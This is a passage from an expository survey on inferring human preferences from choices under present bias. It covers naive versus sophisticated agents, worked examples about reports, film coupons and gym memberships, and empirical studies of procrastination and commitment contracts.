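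People now favored false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation as explanations. Some judges thought that Alice liked the second donut shop better or hadn't known about the nearer one, and one thought that Beth's walker had been on his way to the noodle shop. The model also ranked temptation lower, which Evans and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of rewards that the temptation explanation needs for either walk. They report that people and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations for each walk, but this agreement was easy to reach because there were only four categories, one of which was "other".

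Together, the two experiments suggest that people interpret a detour as a sign of foresight mainly when they already know something about the person. When they see only a single walk and know nothing of the walker's history, many give the same kinds of explanation as a misspecified learner.

In the third experiment, fifty people saw three outings by the same walker, who ate at a donut shop twice and once took Beth's detour to the café. They then judged which of the two places the walker preferred. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts, as the count alone would suggest. It has to treat the detour as noise, so its predictions about what the walker will do next are also very uncertain. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, and a higher one if its prior makes very noisy walkers rare. Among the human judges, 54 percent chose the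 café.

The match between 54 and 59 percent is weak evidence. Fifty-four percent of 50 people is 27, and the paper's reported margin of 7 points already includes an even split. If each judge gave one answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and a 95 percent interval would be twice as wide. The two numbers also measure different things, since 54 percent is the share of people who chose the café and 59 percent is how confident a single reasoner should be in that answer. If every judge had been 59 percent sure of the café and had named the more likely option, all 50 would have chosen it.

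The result counts against the idea that people simply tally choices. If they did, hardly anyone would have picked the café, but about half did. These judges apparently learned as much about the walker's wishes from one deliberate detour as from two visits to a donut shop.

### What the judges could not check

None of these walks was taken by a real person with known preferences, so the experiments could show whether the judges agreed with the model, but not whether either was correct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* says that the team recruited its judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assumed that people set a "gold standard" for simple everyday inferences. That is a reasonable place to start, because agreement is evidence that the model explains behaviour in roughly the way people do, which is useful if people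 are to find its conclusions sensible. But if people are too quick to see temptation in others, a model that matched them perfectly would make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the error in this example. In the first one, the judges of each walk had only one explanation that mentioned temptation, and it suited the walk, so nobody had to decide whether a given walker was naive or sophisticated with everything else held fixed. The labels on the map also helped the judges, because anyone who reads "donut" and "vegetarian café" knows which is supposed to be the temptation. A learner working from coordinates would have to infer that.

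Some separate evidence on how well people judge each other's present bias comes from *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2016), which compared predictions with behaviour. In a survey, 57 accounting students predicted when they and their classmates would submit their choice of company for a project. On average, they expected to submit 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to submit 9 days before. The actual average was 7. In a laboratory experiment in the same draft, participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of a tedious task when the work was immediate than when they chose in advance. They predicted a drop of about 1.4 rounds for other people and almost none for themselves.

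The later journal version of *Asymmetric Naïveté* uses such predictions to estimate β. The participants' actual β was 0.82, but they predicted other people's choices as if β were 0.87 and their own as if it were 1.03. They were therefore completely naive about themselves and fairly accurate about others. This makes human judges somewhat more credible as a standard, since people explain a stranger's walk using their beliefs about others. But the participants predicted a group's average behaviour and didn't have to infer one person's tastes from that person's choices. They also estimated how biased other people are, not whether those people know they are biased, and the interpretation of Beth's detour depends on whether she knows about her own bias.

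## A report and a film coupon: reading the timing of tasks and treats

A route shows which temptations someone passed and which they avoided, but many records contain much less. An employer may record only the date someone finished a report, and a cinema only the day a customer used a coupon. A learner can still infer something about present bias from a date, but the inference again depends on how aware it assumes the person is of their own bias.

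In their 1999 comparison of naive and sophisticated people, O'Donoghue and Rabin work through an example about writing a report, where the unpleasant part comes first, and one about using a film coupon, where the pleasant part comes first.

### Four Saturdays

Someone goes to the cinema every Saturday. This week's film is mediocre, next week's is good, the third is great, and the fourth, with Johnny Depp, is the best. Their enjoyment of the four films would be 3, 5, 8 and 13 units, respectively.

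In the report example, the person has to write a report for work on one of these Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report brings the same benefit later whichever Saturday they choose, so the choice depends only on which film they miss. In the coupon example, the person can't afford a ticket and has a coupon for one film. In both, β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so today's film counts in full and any later film counts for half its value.

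A naive person puts the report off three times. On the first Saturday, missing today's film is a loss of 3, and missing next week's seems a loss of only 2.5. A week later the comparison is 5 against 4, and the week after that it is 8 against 6.5. Each time the person expects to write the report on the next Saturday, and they end up missing the film they most wanted to see.

A sophisticated person works backwards. They know that on the third Saturday they would go to the film, since missing it would count as a loss of 8 and missing the Depp film later as a loss of only 6.5. Putting the report off on the second Saturday therefore means missing the Depp film, a loss of 6.5, while writing it at once means a loss of 5. They will therefore write it on the second Saturday and, knowing this, can safely see the mediocre film on the first.

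With the coupon, the same foresight does harm. The naive person waits two weeks for the Depp film, then gives in and sees the great one, because it is worth 8 now and the Depp film a week later feels worth only 6.5. The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday. They therefore expect to see the good film on the second Saturday, when it would be worth 5 and waiting for the great film would feel worth only 4. On the first Saturday, waiting for the good film feels worth only 2.5, so they use the coupon on the mediocre film, worth 3.

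| | No present bias | Naive, β = 0.5 | Sophisticated, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report on | 1st Saturday, missing a film worth 3 | 4th, missing 13 | 2nd, missing 5 |
| Uses the coupon on | 4th Saturday, for a film worth 13 | 3rd, for 8 | 1st, for 3 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in any one-off activity of this sort, a sophisticated person acts no later than a naive person with the same preferences. Partial awareness may make no difference. With these films, someone with a β̂ of 0.63 behaves exactly like the naive person in both examples.

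### The same dates read backwards

Suppose a learner is given one of these dates and assumes the wrong kind of awareness. It can try to fit the date by changing β while keeping the true film values, or by keeping β at 0.5 and changing its estimates of the film values.

| Record | The person is | The learner assumes | β that would fit | Film values that would fit at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
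| Report on the 4th | naive | sophisticated | under 0.23 | the fourth film is worth under 6 |
| Report on the 2nd | sophisticated | naive | none | the third film is worth at least 10 |
| Coupon on the 1st | sophisticated | naive | at most 0.23 | no later film is worth over 6 |
| Coupon on the 3rd | naive | sophisticated | none | the second film is worth under 4 |

(People in these examples act at once when they are indifferent, which is why some limits are "under" and others "at most".)

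A sophisticated person who finishes the report on the fourth Saturday must have known from the start that this would happen. On the first Saturday they chose to see a film worth 3, knowing they would miss the Depp film on the fourth, so 3 must exceed β times the Depp film's value. If that value is 13, β must be below 3/13, or about 0.23. If β is 0.5, the Depp film must be worth less than 6, so the learner ranks it below the great film, even though this person likes the Depp film best.

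Using the coupon on the first Saturday gives the same fraction. A naive person who takes the mediocre film believes they could have had any of the later films, so its value of 3 must be at least β times the value of the best later film. Either β is at most 0.23 or no later film is worth more than 6. The learner could also suppose that the person especially liked the mediocre film and valued it at 6.5 or more.

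Adjusting β cannot make the naive model fit the other two records. In one, the person writes the report on the second Saturday. A naive person waits on the first Saturday only if 3 is more than 5β, which requires β below 0.6, and writes the report on the second only if 5 is at most 8β, which requires β of at least 0.625, so no β fits both choices. A learner that keeps β at 0.5 has to raise the value of the third film from 8 to at least 10, so that missing it looks bad enough to make the person act, or lower the value of the second from 5 to 4 or less. The person actually acted to keep their later choices from making them miss the fourth film, a motive the naive model cannot represent.

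A sophisticated person who uses the coupon on the third Saturday must prefer the great film now to the Depp film later, so β is at most 8/13, or 0.615. But they also skipped the good film a week earlier, knowing they would get only the great one, which requires β above 0.625, so no β meets both conditions. At β = 0.5, the learner can explain the choice by inferring that the person values the good film below 4 or the great film above 10.

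### When a wrong β hides the error

When some value of β fits the record, the learner can't tell that it has assumed the wrong type, and it infers a severe present bias. This happens with a naive person who has the report to write and a sophisticated person who has the coupon to use. Both do worse than the assumed type would have done, and the learner attributes the whole loss to β.

The error can be much larger than the gap between 0.5 and 0.23. Suppose there are twenty Saturdays, each film is 10 percent better than the one before, and the person's β is 0.9, a slight bias. To a naive person, missing next week's film always seems 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as bad as missing today's, so they put the report off every week and miss the last film, which is about six times as good as the first. A learner that assumes sophistication needs a β below 0.16 to explain this. A sophisticated person with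 a coupon and the same β of 0.9 reasons backward from the last week to the first and uses the coupon at once. A learner that assumes naivety again needs a β of about 0.16 or lower. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that even when no single film can matter very much, a small bias can add up to a severe loss for naive people with unpleasant tasks and for sophisticated people with pleasant ones.

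When no β fits a person's choices, the learner has a sign that its assumption is wrong, but in the four-Saturday examples the conflict is small. The conflicting limits on β are 0.6 and 0.625 for the report, and 0.615 and 0.625 for the coupon. If the third film were worth 8.4 instead of 8, all four people would act on the same dates as before, but a β just under 0.6 would explain the report and a β of 0.6 would explain the coupon, so the learner would no longer have that sign that its assumption was wrong.

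Slips make naive and sophisticated people even harder to tell apart. With softmax choice at α = 2, and forecasts that leave out slips, a sophisticated person with β = 0.5 writes the report on the second Saturday with probability 0.70. The naive model gives this date a probability of only 0.09 at β = 0.5, but 0.23 at β = 0.65, so a single report favours the true explanation over the best naive one by only about 3 to 1. When a naive person writes the report on the fourth Saturday, the wrong explanation fits better than the right one. The naive model with the true β gives that date a probability of 0.61, while the sophisticated model with β = 0.1 gives it 0.97. Many such reports would reveal the right explanation, because a naive person who sometimes slips finishes about one report in eight on the second or third Saturday. A sophisticated person with β near 0.2 would show about the right mix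 of first and fourth Saturdays, but would finish on the second or third less than 1 percent of the time.

In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student must write a paper on Friday evening, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either other day. Writing it means missing televised sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Without present bias, the student would write on Saturday. With β = 0.5, a sophisticated student writes on Friday, because they foresee that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday.

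A naive student would see no such danger. Writing on Friday is worth 12β − 3 to them, and planning to write on Saturday is worth 10β, so they would write on Friday only if β were at least 1.5, which would mean caring more about the future than the present. A learner that keeps β at 0.5 has to conclude that the student values Saturday's college football at 12 or more instead of 8. Small changes to the numbers won't make the naive model fit here, although they did with the films.

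When both Saturday records come from one person, each can also be used to check the other. A learner that assumes the person is sophisticated and infers a β under 0.23 from the late report would predict that they use a coupon on the first Saturday, whereas the naive person uses it on the third.

### When nobody knows the costs

All of these inversions relied on knowing at least some of the film values, but a real record of completion dates rarely shows what the person gave up each day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask what an observer could learn about present bias and awareness without that information.

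The assumptions favor the observer. A person can complete a task once before a deadline, and may face a penalty for missing it. Each day they see how burdensome or rewarding the task would be that day and decide whether to do it. These daily values are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which the person knows but the observer does not. The observer does know the exact probability that the person completes the task on each day if they haven't already, which is equivalent to having unlimited records of the same situation. If the values could vary in any way from day to day, the observer could infer nothing from the timing, because any completion date could be explained by the task happening to be easy that day.

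Heidhues and Strack first prove that the probability of completing the task on a given day never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β, δ and β̂. Early on, it makes sense to wait for an easier day. With fewer days left, waiting is worth less, so the person settles for a harder day. A person without present bias would therefore also rush at the deadline.

Their main theorem covers any series of completion probabilities that never falls and stays strictly between 0 and 1. For any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs would lead a sophisticated person to produce exactly that series. The same holds for a fully naive person if δ is below 1 and there is a penalty for missing the deadline. So an observer can't tell from the dates alone how present-biased the person is, or whether they know it.

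A two-day example shows how this can happen. Someone has two days to pay a parking fine and faces a later penalty of 10 if they don't. On each day, paying is easy with probability 30 percent, awkward with probability 30 percent and very awkward with probability 40 percent. The table describes three people, each with different costs for easy, awkward and very awkward days, and with δ = 1.

| Person | Cost on an easy, awkward and very awkward day | Cost of waiting, as seen on day 1 |
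|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1, 8, 12 | 6.70 |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | 1, 4, 8 | 2.75 |
| Naive, β = 0.5 | 1, 4, 8 | 2.35 |

On the second day, the person without present bias does the task if the effort is under 10, and the two present-biased people do it if the effort is under 5. All three do it on an easy or an awkward day, but not on a very awkward one.

On the first day, the sophisticated person expects this, so waiting costs them 0.5 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 10) = 2.75. The naive person believes they would pay tomorrow even on a very awkward day, since 8 is less than 10, so they replace the 10 in that sum with 8. Both pay today if the cost is 1 and wait if it is 4. The person without present bias pays if the cost is 1 and waits if it is 8. All three therefore pay on the first day with probability 30 percent and, if they don't, on the second with probability 60 percent. An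 observer sees the same record for each of them, even though they have different beliefs about the next day and a very awkward day affects them differently.

The proof for sophisticated people extends this construction to any number of days. Each day has a cutoff, the payoff at which the person is indifferent between acting and waiting. Heidhues and Strack place one possible payoff at each day's cutoff, one above all the cutoffs, and one below them all, and give each payoff the probability needed to match the observed series. This leaves a set of linear equations for the cutoffs, which always has a solution.

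For naive people, the proof starts with a guess at the cutoffs, builds a distribution that gives the right completion probabilities, and calculates the cutoffs that this distribution would produce. Higher guesses produce higher cutoffs, so Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some guess matches the cutoffs it produces.

That last step fails for partially naive people, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In a 2019 version of the paper, Heidhues and Strack explain why with an example. A small immediate tax on completing a pleasant task can make a person who knows they are present-biased better off, because it stops their later selves from settling for a poor day. Better payoffs can therefore make waiting look worse. Partial naivety might leave a pattern in the dates that full naivety and full sophistication do not, though the paper doesn't show that it does.

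### What the shape of the noise decides

Researchers estimate β from completion dates, and the theorem implies that their estimates depend on what they assume about the payoffs. To show how strongly, Heidhues and Strack simulate a person with no present bias who has five days to complete a task, with payoffs spread evenly over a range. The observer knows δ and the average and spread of the payoffs, and gets only the shape of the distribution wrong. The best-fitting β is then about 0.82 for a normal distribution, 0.76 for a logistic one, 0.63 for a Laplace one and 0.56 for an extreme-value one. Whether the observer assumes naivety or sophistication changes each estimate by less than 0.01. An observer who picked the best-fitting of these four shapes would report that the person is naive and has a β of 0.82.

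In a variant where the person really is naive, with β = 0.9, adding more days to the record eventually makes the estimate less accurate.

This matters for reward learners because softmax assumes a particular shape for the noise in people's choices. In a choice between two options, it is mathematically equivalent to adding logistic noise to the difference in their values. Other researchers have proved that β can be recovered from a naive person's completion dates if the noise is logistic and both its spread and δ are known. A learner built on softmax may therefore return a precise β, with much of that precision coming from its formula for slips. Inference is more reliable in the film examples, where the learner knows what each Saturday offers.

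Adding more deadlines doesn't seem to solve the problem. Drivers in New York face a series of penalties for an unpaid parking ticket, and the pressure to pay builds up to each deadline and then drops. The theorem's proof does not carry over to this pattern, so Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, tried numerical examples with deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60. They compared someone with no present bias to someone with β = 0.8, adjusting the second person's costs to match the first's behaviour as closely as possible. The range of daily costs shrank from about 1,500 to 1,100, and the two curves became nearly identical. With enough data one could in principle tell them apart, but only because Heffetz and colleagues had assumed a simple cost formula. Awareness of present bias changed behaviour too little to show on their graphs.

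### Asking what the wait is worth

Heidhues and Strack can recover something about β if the observer also learns what waiting is worth to the person each day. For a tax return, the observer could ask how much the person would pay to have it filed for them immediately. In the parking example, people with identical payment dates would give different answers to this question. At the end of the first day, the person with no present bias would pay up to 6.70 to be rid of the fine, the sophisticated person up to 2.75 and the naive person up to 2.35.

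Over a longer period, changes in these amounts also help show why someone waits. The value of waiting should drop quickly as the days run out if they are waiting for a possible easier day, but change more slowly if they dislike doing the task now. For sophisticated people whose utility is linear in money, Heidhues and Strack turn this into a set of inequalities that β and δ must satisfy. Allowing for partial naivety requires numerical methods.

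Even then the observer needs a lot of data. In the simulation above, where the true β is 1 and the observer knows δ, five days of dates and payments leave every β between 0.82 and 1.28 possible. Twenty days narrow β to a small range. If the observer doesn't know δ, twenty days still don't rule out a β of 0.84.

### Changing the dates on offer

Changing the dates available to the same person can also reveal whether they are aware of their present bias. Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, proves that adding a date the person doesn't use can make them finish later only if they are naive, and earlier only if they are sophisticated.

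The report shows both effects. Suppose the employer allows only some of the four Saturdays:

| Saturdays allowed | Naive person writes the report on | Sophisticated person writes it on |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| 2nd and 4th | 2nd | 2nd |
| 2nd, 3rd and 4th | 4th | 2nd |

Awareness makes no difference when there are only two dates, because a person who skips the first must write the report on the second. If the employer offers the 2nd and 4th Saturdays and adds the 3rd, the naive person moves from the 2nd to the 4th. They skip the 2nd because they believe they will write the report on the 3rd, then put it off again. If the employer instead offers the 2nd and 3rd and adds the 4th, the sophisticated person moves from the 3rd to the 2nd, because they foresee that they would put it off again on the 3rd.

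To draw these conclusions, a learner needs data on the same person, or comparable people, choosing from different sets of dates while their preferences stay the same. It does not need β or the value of any film. In an earlier version, *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (2016), Freeman imagines a professor who moves a deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student may start later, expecting to use the extra time well. A sophisticated student may finish sooner than under the original deadline, fearing that the work will otherwise still be undone just before an important exam.

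Freeman and Laughren (2024) ran such a test in *Task completion without commitment*, and most participants did something else. Over four days, each person chose between doing a set of tedious online chores "today" or "not today" under many schedules, each with two or three possible dates. A schedule might require 16 chores on the first day, 20 on the second or 25 on the third. The experimenters had chosen in advance which one schedule would count, but didn't tell the participants.

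People mostly wanted to get the chores over with. When choosing between two dates, they chose to work immediately 78 percent of the time, and still did so 52 percent of the time when waiting would have meant fewer chores. Of 82 participants, 50 were consistent over time in every test, and 29 of those always worked on the first day they could. Because there were so few reversals, the experiment provided little evidence about whether people were aware of their own present bias.

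Awareness of present bias can't explain this early work the way it explains the student's writing on Friday, because a choice between two dates leaves no later decisions to guard against. A quasi-hyperbolic model can fit the data only with β above 1. Freeman and Laughren reject dread of the chores as an explanation, since it would wrongly predict early work in a similar experiment. They suggest instead that waiting may carry a fixed mental burden, or that people may simply like to get started. A learner without a term for such motives would have to attribute the early work to something else, such as an odd liking for today's chores.

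### Other reasons for being late

Some people also finish reports late because they forget. Heffetz and colleagues model someone who is less likely to remember a task today if they forgot it yesterday, and who may or may not know how forgetful they are. Forgetting can produce some patterns of dates that no model without it can. Still, Heffetz and colleagues doubt that the data researchers usually have is enough to measure it.

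People may underestimate their own delays because they are naive about their present bias, but Ericson and Laibson also list forgetting and overconfidence about how much effort a task will take as possible causes. Someone who thinks the report will take an hour, when it will take all day, may keep putting it off even if they judge their present bias correctly. Some delay is also reasonable. For example, people may wait for more interesting work to come along, which is one of the causes that *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* (Chebolu and Dayan, 2024) compares with real data.

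*A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* proposes that people procrastinate largely to avoid bad news about their own competence. Its simulated people learn how competent they are from how well their work goes, and they incur an extra penalty whenever the news is bad. They can avoid finding out by putting a task off or making little effort. The paper argues that this account explains which tasks people avoid, why avoiding them feels bad, and when they finally start better than discounting does.

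Someone who is afraid of doing the report badly might also write it on the fourth Saturday. A learner that allowed only for present bias could fit that date with β = 0.5 if it assumed the person was naive, or with β below 0.23 if it assumed they were sophisticated. Either way, it would predict that the person will write the report sooner if the early films are bad enough. But a person with this fear may leave the report until the last week even if there is nothing on at the cinema.

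## Gym memberships bought and not used, and commitments declined

Buying a gym membership is evidence of what someone planned, because people pay for it before they have to exercise. A completion date shows only when they acted. In Skalse and Abate's gym problem, the naive person buys a membership and then goes home without exercising, while the sophisticated person never buys one.

In the earlier version of this gym example, the learner chose between only two possible benefits, 30 and 12. Here the benefit, B, can be any number, while the fee is still 1, the effort 16 and the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the gym door, exercising is worth B/2 − 16 to either person, so both exercise only if B is above 32. On the first day, buying and then exercising is worth B/3 − 8 − 1, which is positive if B is above 27.

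| Benefit B | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| under 27 | goes home without buying | goes home without buying |
| 27 to 32 | buys, then goes home | goes home without buying |
| over 32 | buys and exercises | buys and exercises |

### A membership enjoyed for its own sake

Buying the membership and then going home appears only in the naive column. A learner that assumes the person is sophisticated can explain this behavior in two ways. It can infer that exercise is worth at least 32 to the person, who bought the membership intending to use it and went home by mistake. Or it can infer that the person enjoys having the membership, so buying it gives a positive reward instead of −1.

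With softmax choice at α = 3, and forecasts that leave out slips, the first explanation fits best when B is just over 32. The person is then almost indifferent at the door, and the whole record has a probability of about 0.50. Under the second explanation, with B at 30 and a reward of +1 for the membership, the probability is 0.91. One purchase therefore favors the second explanation only weakly. Ten purchases, each followed by an evening at home, would have a probability of 0.38 under the second explanation and less than 0.001 under the first, so the learner would become confident that this person likes owning gym memberships.

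The naive model with the true rewards also gives each purchase and evening at home a probability of 0.91. The probabilities match exactly because a membership worth +1 in itself looks as attractive on the first day as the naive person's plan to exercise. More records of the same kind therefore can't distinguish a person who enjoys having the card from one who keeps failing to use it. If the gym closed for repairs but kept selling memberships, the person who enjoys having the card would be more likely to buy one.

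### What a refusal says about exercise

A sophisticated person who values exercise at 30 does not buy. The correct inference is only that B is below 32, but a learner that assumes naivety concludes that B is below 27, which rules out the true value of 30.

The two limits are close together here because of the hyperbolic weights. With quasi-hyperbolic weights and β = 0.5, a naive person buys whenever 0.5 × (B − 16) exceeds 1, which means B above 18. The sophisticated person still needs B to be above 32. The learner's limit therefore falls to 18, and since the effort and the fee come to 17, it infers that exercise has a long-run value of at most 1 to this person, when the true value is 13.

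### Members who paid $17 a visit

Many customers of real gyms buy memberships and don't use them. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs from 1997 to 2001. At two of the clubs, customers could pay $70 to $85 a month on a contract that renewed automatically until they cancelled, pay ten times the monthly fee for a year, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Staff swiped a member's card at each visit, so the attendance figures are unusually good.

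The main comparison covers 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid for it without a large subsidy from an employer. In their first six months they paid about $75 and went 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 with the pass. Four in five would have saved money by buying passes for the same number of visits. The earliest to join lost an average of $614 over their whole membership, out of $1,423 spent.

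A learner that had data only on the contracts, and assumed that people forecast their own attendance correctly, would infer that these members exercised at least twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier give this as an example of the mistake economists risk when they infer preferences from contract choices. If the learner also had data on visits, it would have to explain the extra $32 or so a month some other way, for example by inferring that people enjoy being members.

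They consider the explanation that people like being members, which might make them feel virtuous or impress their friends. But the ten-visit pass also comes with a card to show people, and an annual contract should give more of this pleasure than a monthly one because it signals more resolve. In fact, monthly members were 17 percent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months. This is a good argument that a taste for membership isn't the whole explanation, though it could still play a small part.

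Several other explanations fail more clearly. The sums are too small for a dislike of unpredictable bills to matter much. Buying a pass requires only one short form, so inconvenience doesn't explain the choice either. People also weren't simply unaware of the cheaper option. One health insurer listed a $6 price per visit alongside its discount on memberships, and the 1,566 monthly gym members it covered still paid $10.31 a visit.

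### Why overpaying does not prove naivety

In the toy gym example, a membership doesn't help a sophisticated person, but a real flat-fee contract makes every further visit free, which can be enough to get someone to go.

A person with β = 0.5 could go to the gym on four evenings a month. Each visit takes $12 worth of effort and brings a later benefit worth $30. With a ten-visit pass, each visit also uses up a $10 coupon that they will have to replace, so on the evening itself a visit is worth 0.5 × (30 − 10) − 12 = −2, and they stay at home. With a membership it is worth 0.5 × 30 − 12 = 3, and they go. Each visit has a long-run value of 30 − 12 = $18, so four are worth $72, slightly more than a $70 monthly fee. This person knows exactly how often they will go and is right to buy the membership, even though it works out to $17.50 a visit.

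The delay between members' last visit and the end of their contract is evidence against this reading. It averaged 2.31 full months and cost them $187 on average, although they could cancel with just a written note or a trip to the club.

Suppose cancelling is $15 worth of trouble, each day's delay wastes $2.33 of a $70 fee, and β is 0.7. Cancelling tomorrow feels like a cost of 0.7 × (15 + 2.33) = $12.13, which is less than the $15 cost of cancelling now. A naive person therefore puts it off every day, always expecting to do it the next day. A sophisticated person knows they will be tempted to wait again tomorrow. They would accept a two-day delay, which feels like a cost of $13.77, but not a three-day delay, which feels like $15.40, so they cancel within two days.

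DellaVigna and Malmendier's own calculation lets the effort of cancelling vary from day to day. It predicts that a sophisticated member who still uses the gym a little will delay cancelling by under 15 days, even with β as low as 0.5. A similar but naive member with β = 0.7 will delay by over 60 days, about as long as the real members did. This match requires the effort to vary fairly little, because otherwise a naive member would cancel on the first really convenient day.

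Members who paid more per visit also tended to take longer to cancel. The correlation is only about 0.19, but we would expect one if both habits had the same cause. Forgetfulness, for instance, could explain why someone cancelled late, but not why they overpaid while they were still going to the gym.

The direct evidence about beliefs is thinner. In a survey of 48 people at a California shopping mall, gym-goers expected to make 9.5 visits the following month, while members of the New England clubs averaged 4.2 a month. The two groups were different people on opposite coasts, and DellaVigna and Malmendier advise caution, especially about the survey's hypothetical questions.

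They conclude that overconfidence explains the findings best, but they leave open what people were overconfident about. Members may have overestimated their future self-control or how efficiently they get things done, including cancelling. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the pattern. A learner that assumes these customers are naive about present bias would probably do better than one that assumes they foresee everything, but it might still be wrong about the cause.

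### Good reasons to refuse a penalty

It seems that people who know they will skip the gym should welcome a commitment. Suppose the sophisticated person in the gym problem can agree on the first day to a penalty of 2 for going home on the second. At the door, exercising is then worth −1 and going home −2, so they would exercise. They would therefore buy the membership and sign the commitment, ending up with a long-run value of 13 instead of 0.

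This suggests a simple rule in which the learner treats signing as proof of sophistication and refusing as proof that the person has no present bias. The second half of the rule can cause large errors. Someone who doesn't discount at all and still declines the membership must value exercise at less than 17. So when a person who values exercise at 30 declines, the learner would wrongly conclude that exercise isn't worth the effort to them.

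But a sophisticated person may have good reason to refuse. Suppose there is a probability q that they will be ill on the second day and have to pay the penalty. On the first day, buying and signing is then worth

−1 + (1 − q) × 2 − q × 1 = 1 − 3q

so if the chance of illness is above one in three, they turn down both the membership and the penalty.

*Who chooses commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result. When there is a moderate chance that the effort will exceed the benefit, a present-biased person should want no penalty contract, and people who expect more present bias in themselves should find the contract less attractive because they expect to pay the penalty more often.

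One of their examples shows how little uncertainty it takes to make a person decline a commitment. In a rescaled version, going to the gym has a benefit of 8 and an effort that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A person with β̂ = 0.8 expects to go whenever the effort is below 6.4. A penalty big enough to make them go every day would gain them an average of 0.8 on the 16 percent of days when the effort is between 6.4 and 8, but lose them an average of 1 on the 20 percent of days when it is above 8, so they are better off without it. Smaller penalties are no better, since the person would sometimes stay at home and pay.

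People often refuse offers of commitment. Carrera and colleagues list 33 earlier studies that offered people some form of it. When the contract put people's own money at risk as a penalty, an average of 22 percent accepted. The market for formal commitment outside experiments is small. Dean (2022) notes in the lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control* that behavioural economists created most of the products on offer, and Ericson and Laibson list the rarity of pure commitment among the field's open questions. A learner that took every refusal as proof that the person had no present bias would reach that conclusion about nearly four out of five of the people offered those penalty contracts.

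### Contracts to go more and contracts to go less

Signing a commitment contract doesn't prove sophistication either. In 2015 and 2016, Carrera and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a fitness centre in a Midwestern city. Each participant chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the usual interpretation is that anyone who takes it wants to put pressure on their later self. Participants also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came on 11 days or fewer. In the first two of the three waves, participants answered both questions again with thresholds of 8 and 16 days.

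| Threshold | Accepted the contract to go more | Accepted the contract to go less | Accepted "less", among those who accepted "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 days | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 days | 32% | 27% | 43% |

People who want to exercise more have reason to take the first contract and avoid the second. Yet nearly half of those who took the first also took the second at the same threshold. People who accepted one contract were more likely than average to accept the other. Of those who agreed to come on 11 days or fewer, 67 percent also agreed to come on at least 12, compared with 49 percent of all participants.

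Carrera and colleagues attribute this to people misjudging what the contracts are worth, and perhaps to a habit of saying yes to offers. Random errors don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. If 5 percent of people want a contract and 10 percent of choices are mistakes, then 14 percent accept it, about two-thirds of them by mistake.

They also checked whether participants had misread the questions or stopped paying attention. Excluding everyone who failed an attention or comprehension test lowered acceptance of the "less" contracts only from 31 to 30 percent. People who expected to make frequent visits rated their chances higher under the "more" contract and lower under the "less" contract, so they could evidently tell the two apart. The "less" contracts also appealed to people who would not otherwise have stayed under the limit.

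The experiment also changed people's awareness directly. In the second and third waves, half of the participants first saw a graph of their own past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Carrera and colleagues estimate that this lowered the average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78, while the actual β was 0.54 in both groups. The informed group was 8 percentage points less likely to accept the "more" contracts, which an average of 52 percent of people who weren't given the information accepted. If signing up were a sign of awareness, the informed group should have signed up more.

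Suppose a learner applies Bayes' theorem to these figures, starting with even odds on whether a participant belongs to the informed group, who accept 44 percent of the time, or the other group, who accept 52 percent. An acceptance lowers its probability for the informed group to 46 percent, and a refusal raises it to 54 percent. Both changes are small and in the opposite direction to the simple rule. The informed group was far from fully sophisticated, so the figures compare two degrees of partial awareness.

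Accepting a contract was also a weak indicator of present bias itself. People who took the 12-day contract had an estimated β of 0.50 and a β̂ of 0.81, compared with 0.55 and 0.84 for all participants. Counting only people who accepted "more" and refused "less" does not seem to help, because Carrera and colleagues found that this group showed no greater desire to change their behaviour on a separate measure.

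That measure uses prices. Someone who expects to visit the gym 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would give up more than that to get the incentive, they presumably want it to make them go more often. On average, participants valued each additional visit by their later selves at $1.78 on top of the payment, so they had some awareness of a problem. The measure also rose in the informed group, as a measure of awareness should. It works better than a yes-or-no offer because errors can push stated prices up or down and roughly cancel over many people. For one individual it is very noisy, so it is less useful to a learner with a single user.

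The contracts did increase gym visits. In the third wave, the experimenters assigned the 12-day contract to some participants at random, and it added 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who hadn't. But 35 percent of those who wanted it and got it missed the target and lost the $80. In Carrera and colleagues' model, taking the contract cost the average person who chose it $18.69 in long-run terms.

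### Signatures with other causes

Broken commitments are common elsewhere too. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs field experiments, describes a savings product for which 55 percent of people who signed up defaulted and forfeited one to two days' wages. A review for the same project found that in similar studies, often more than half of those who signed up failed to follow through.

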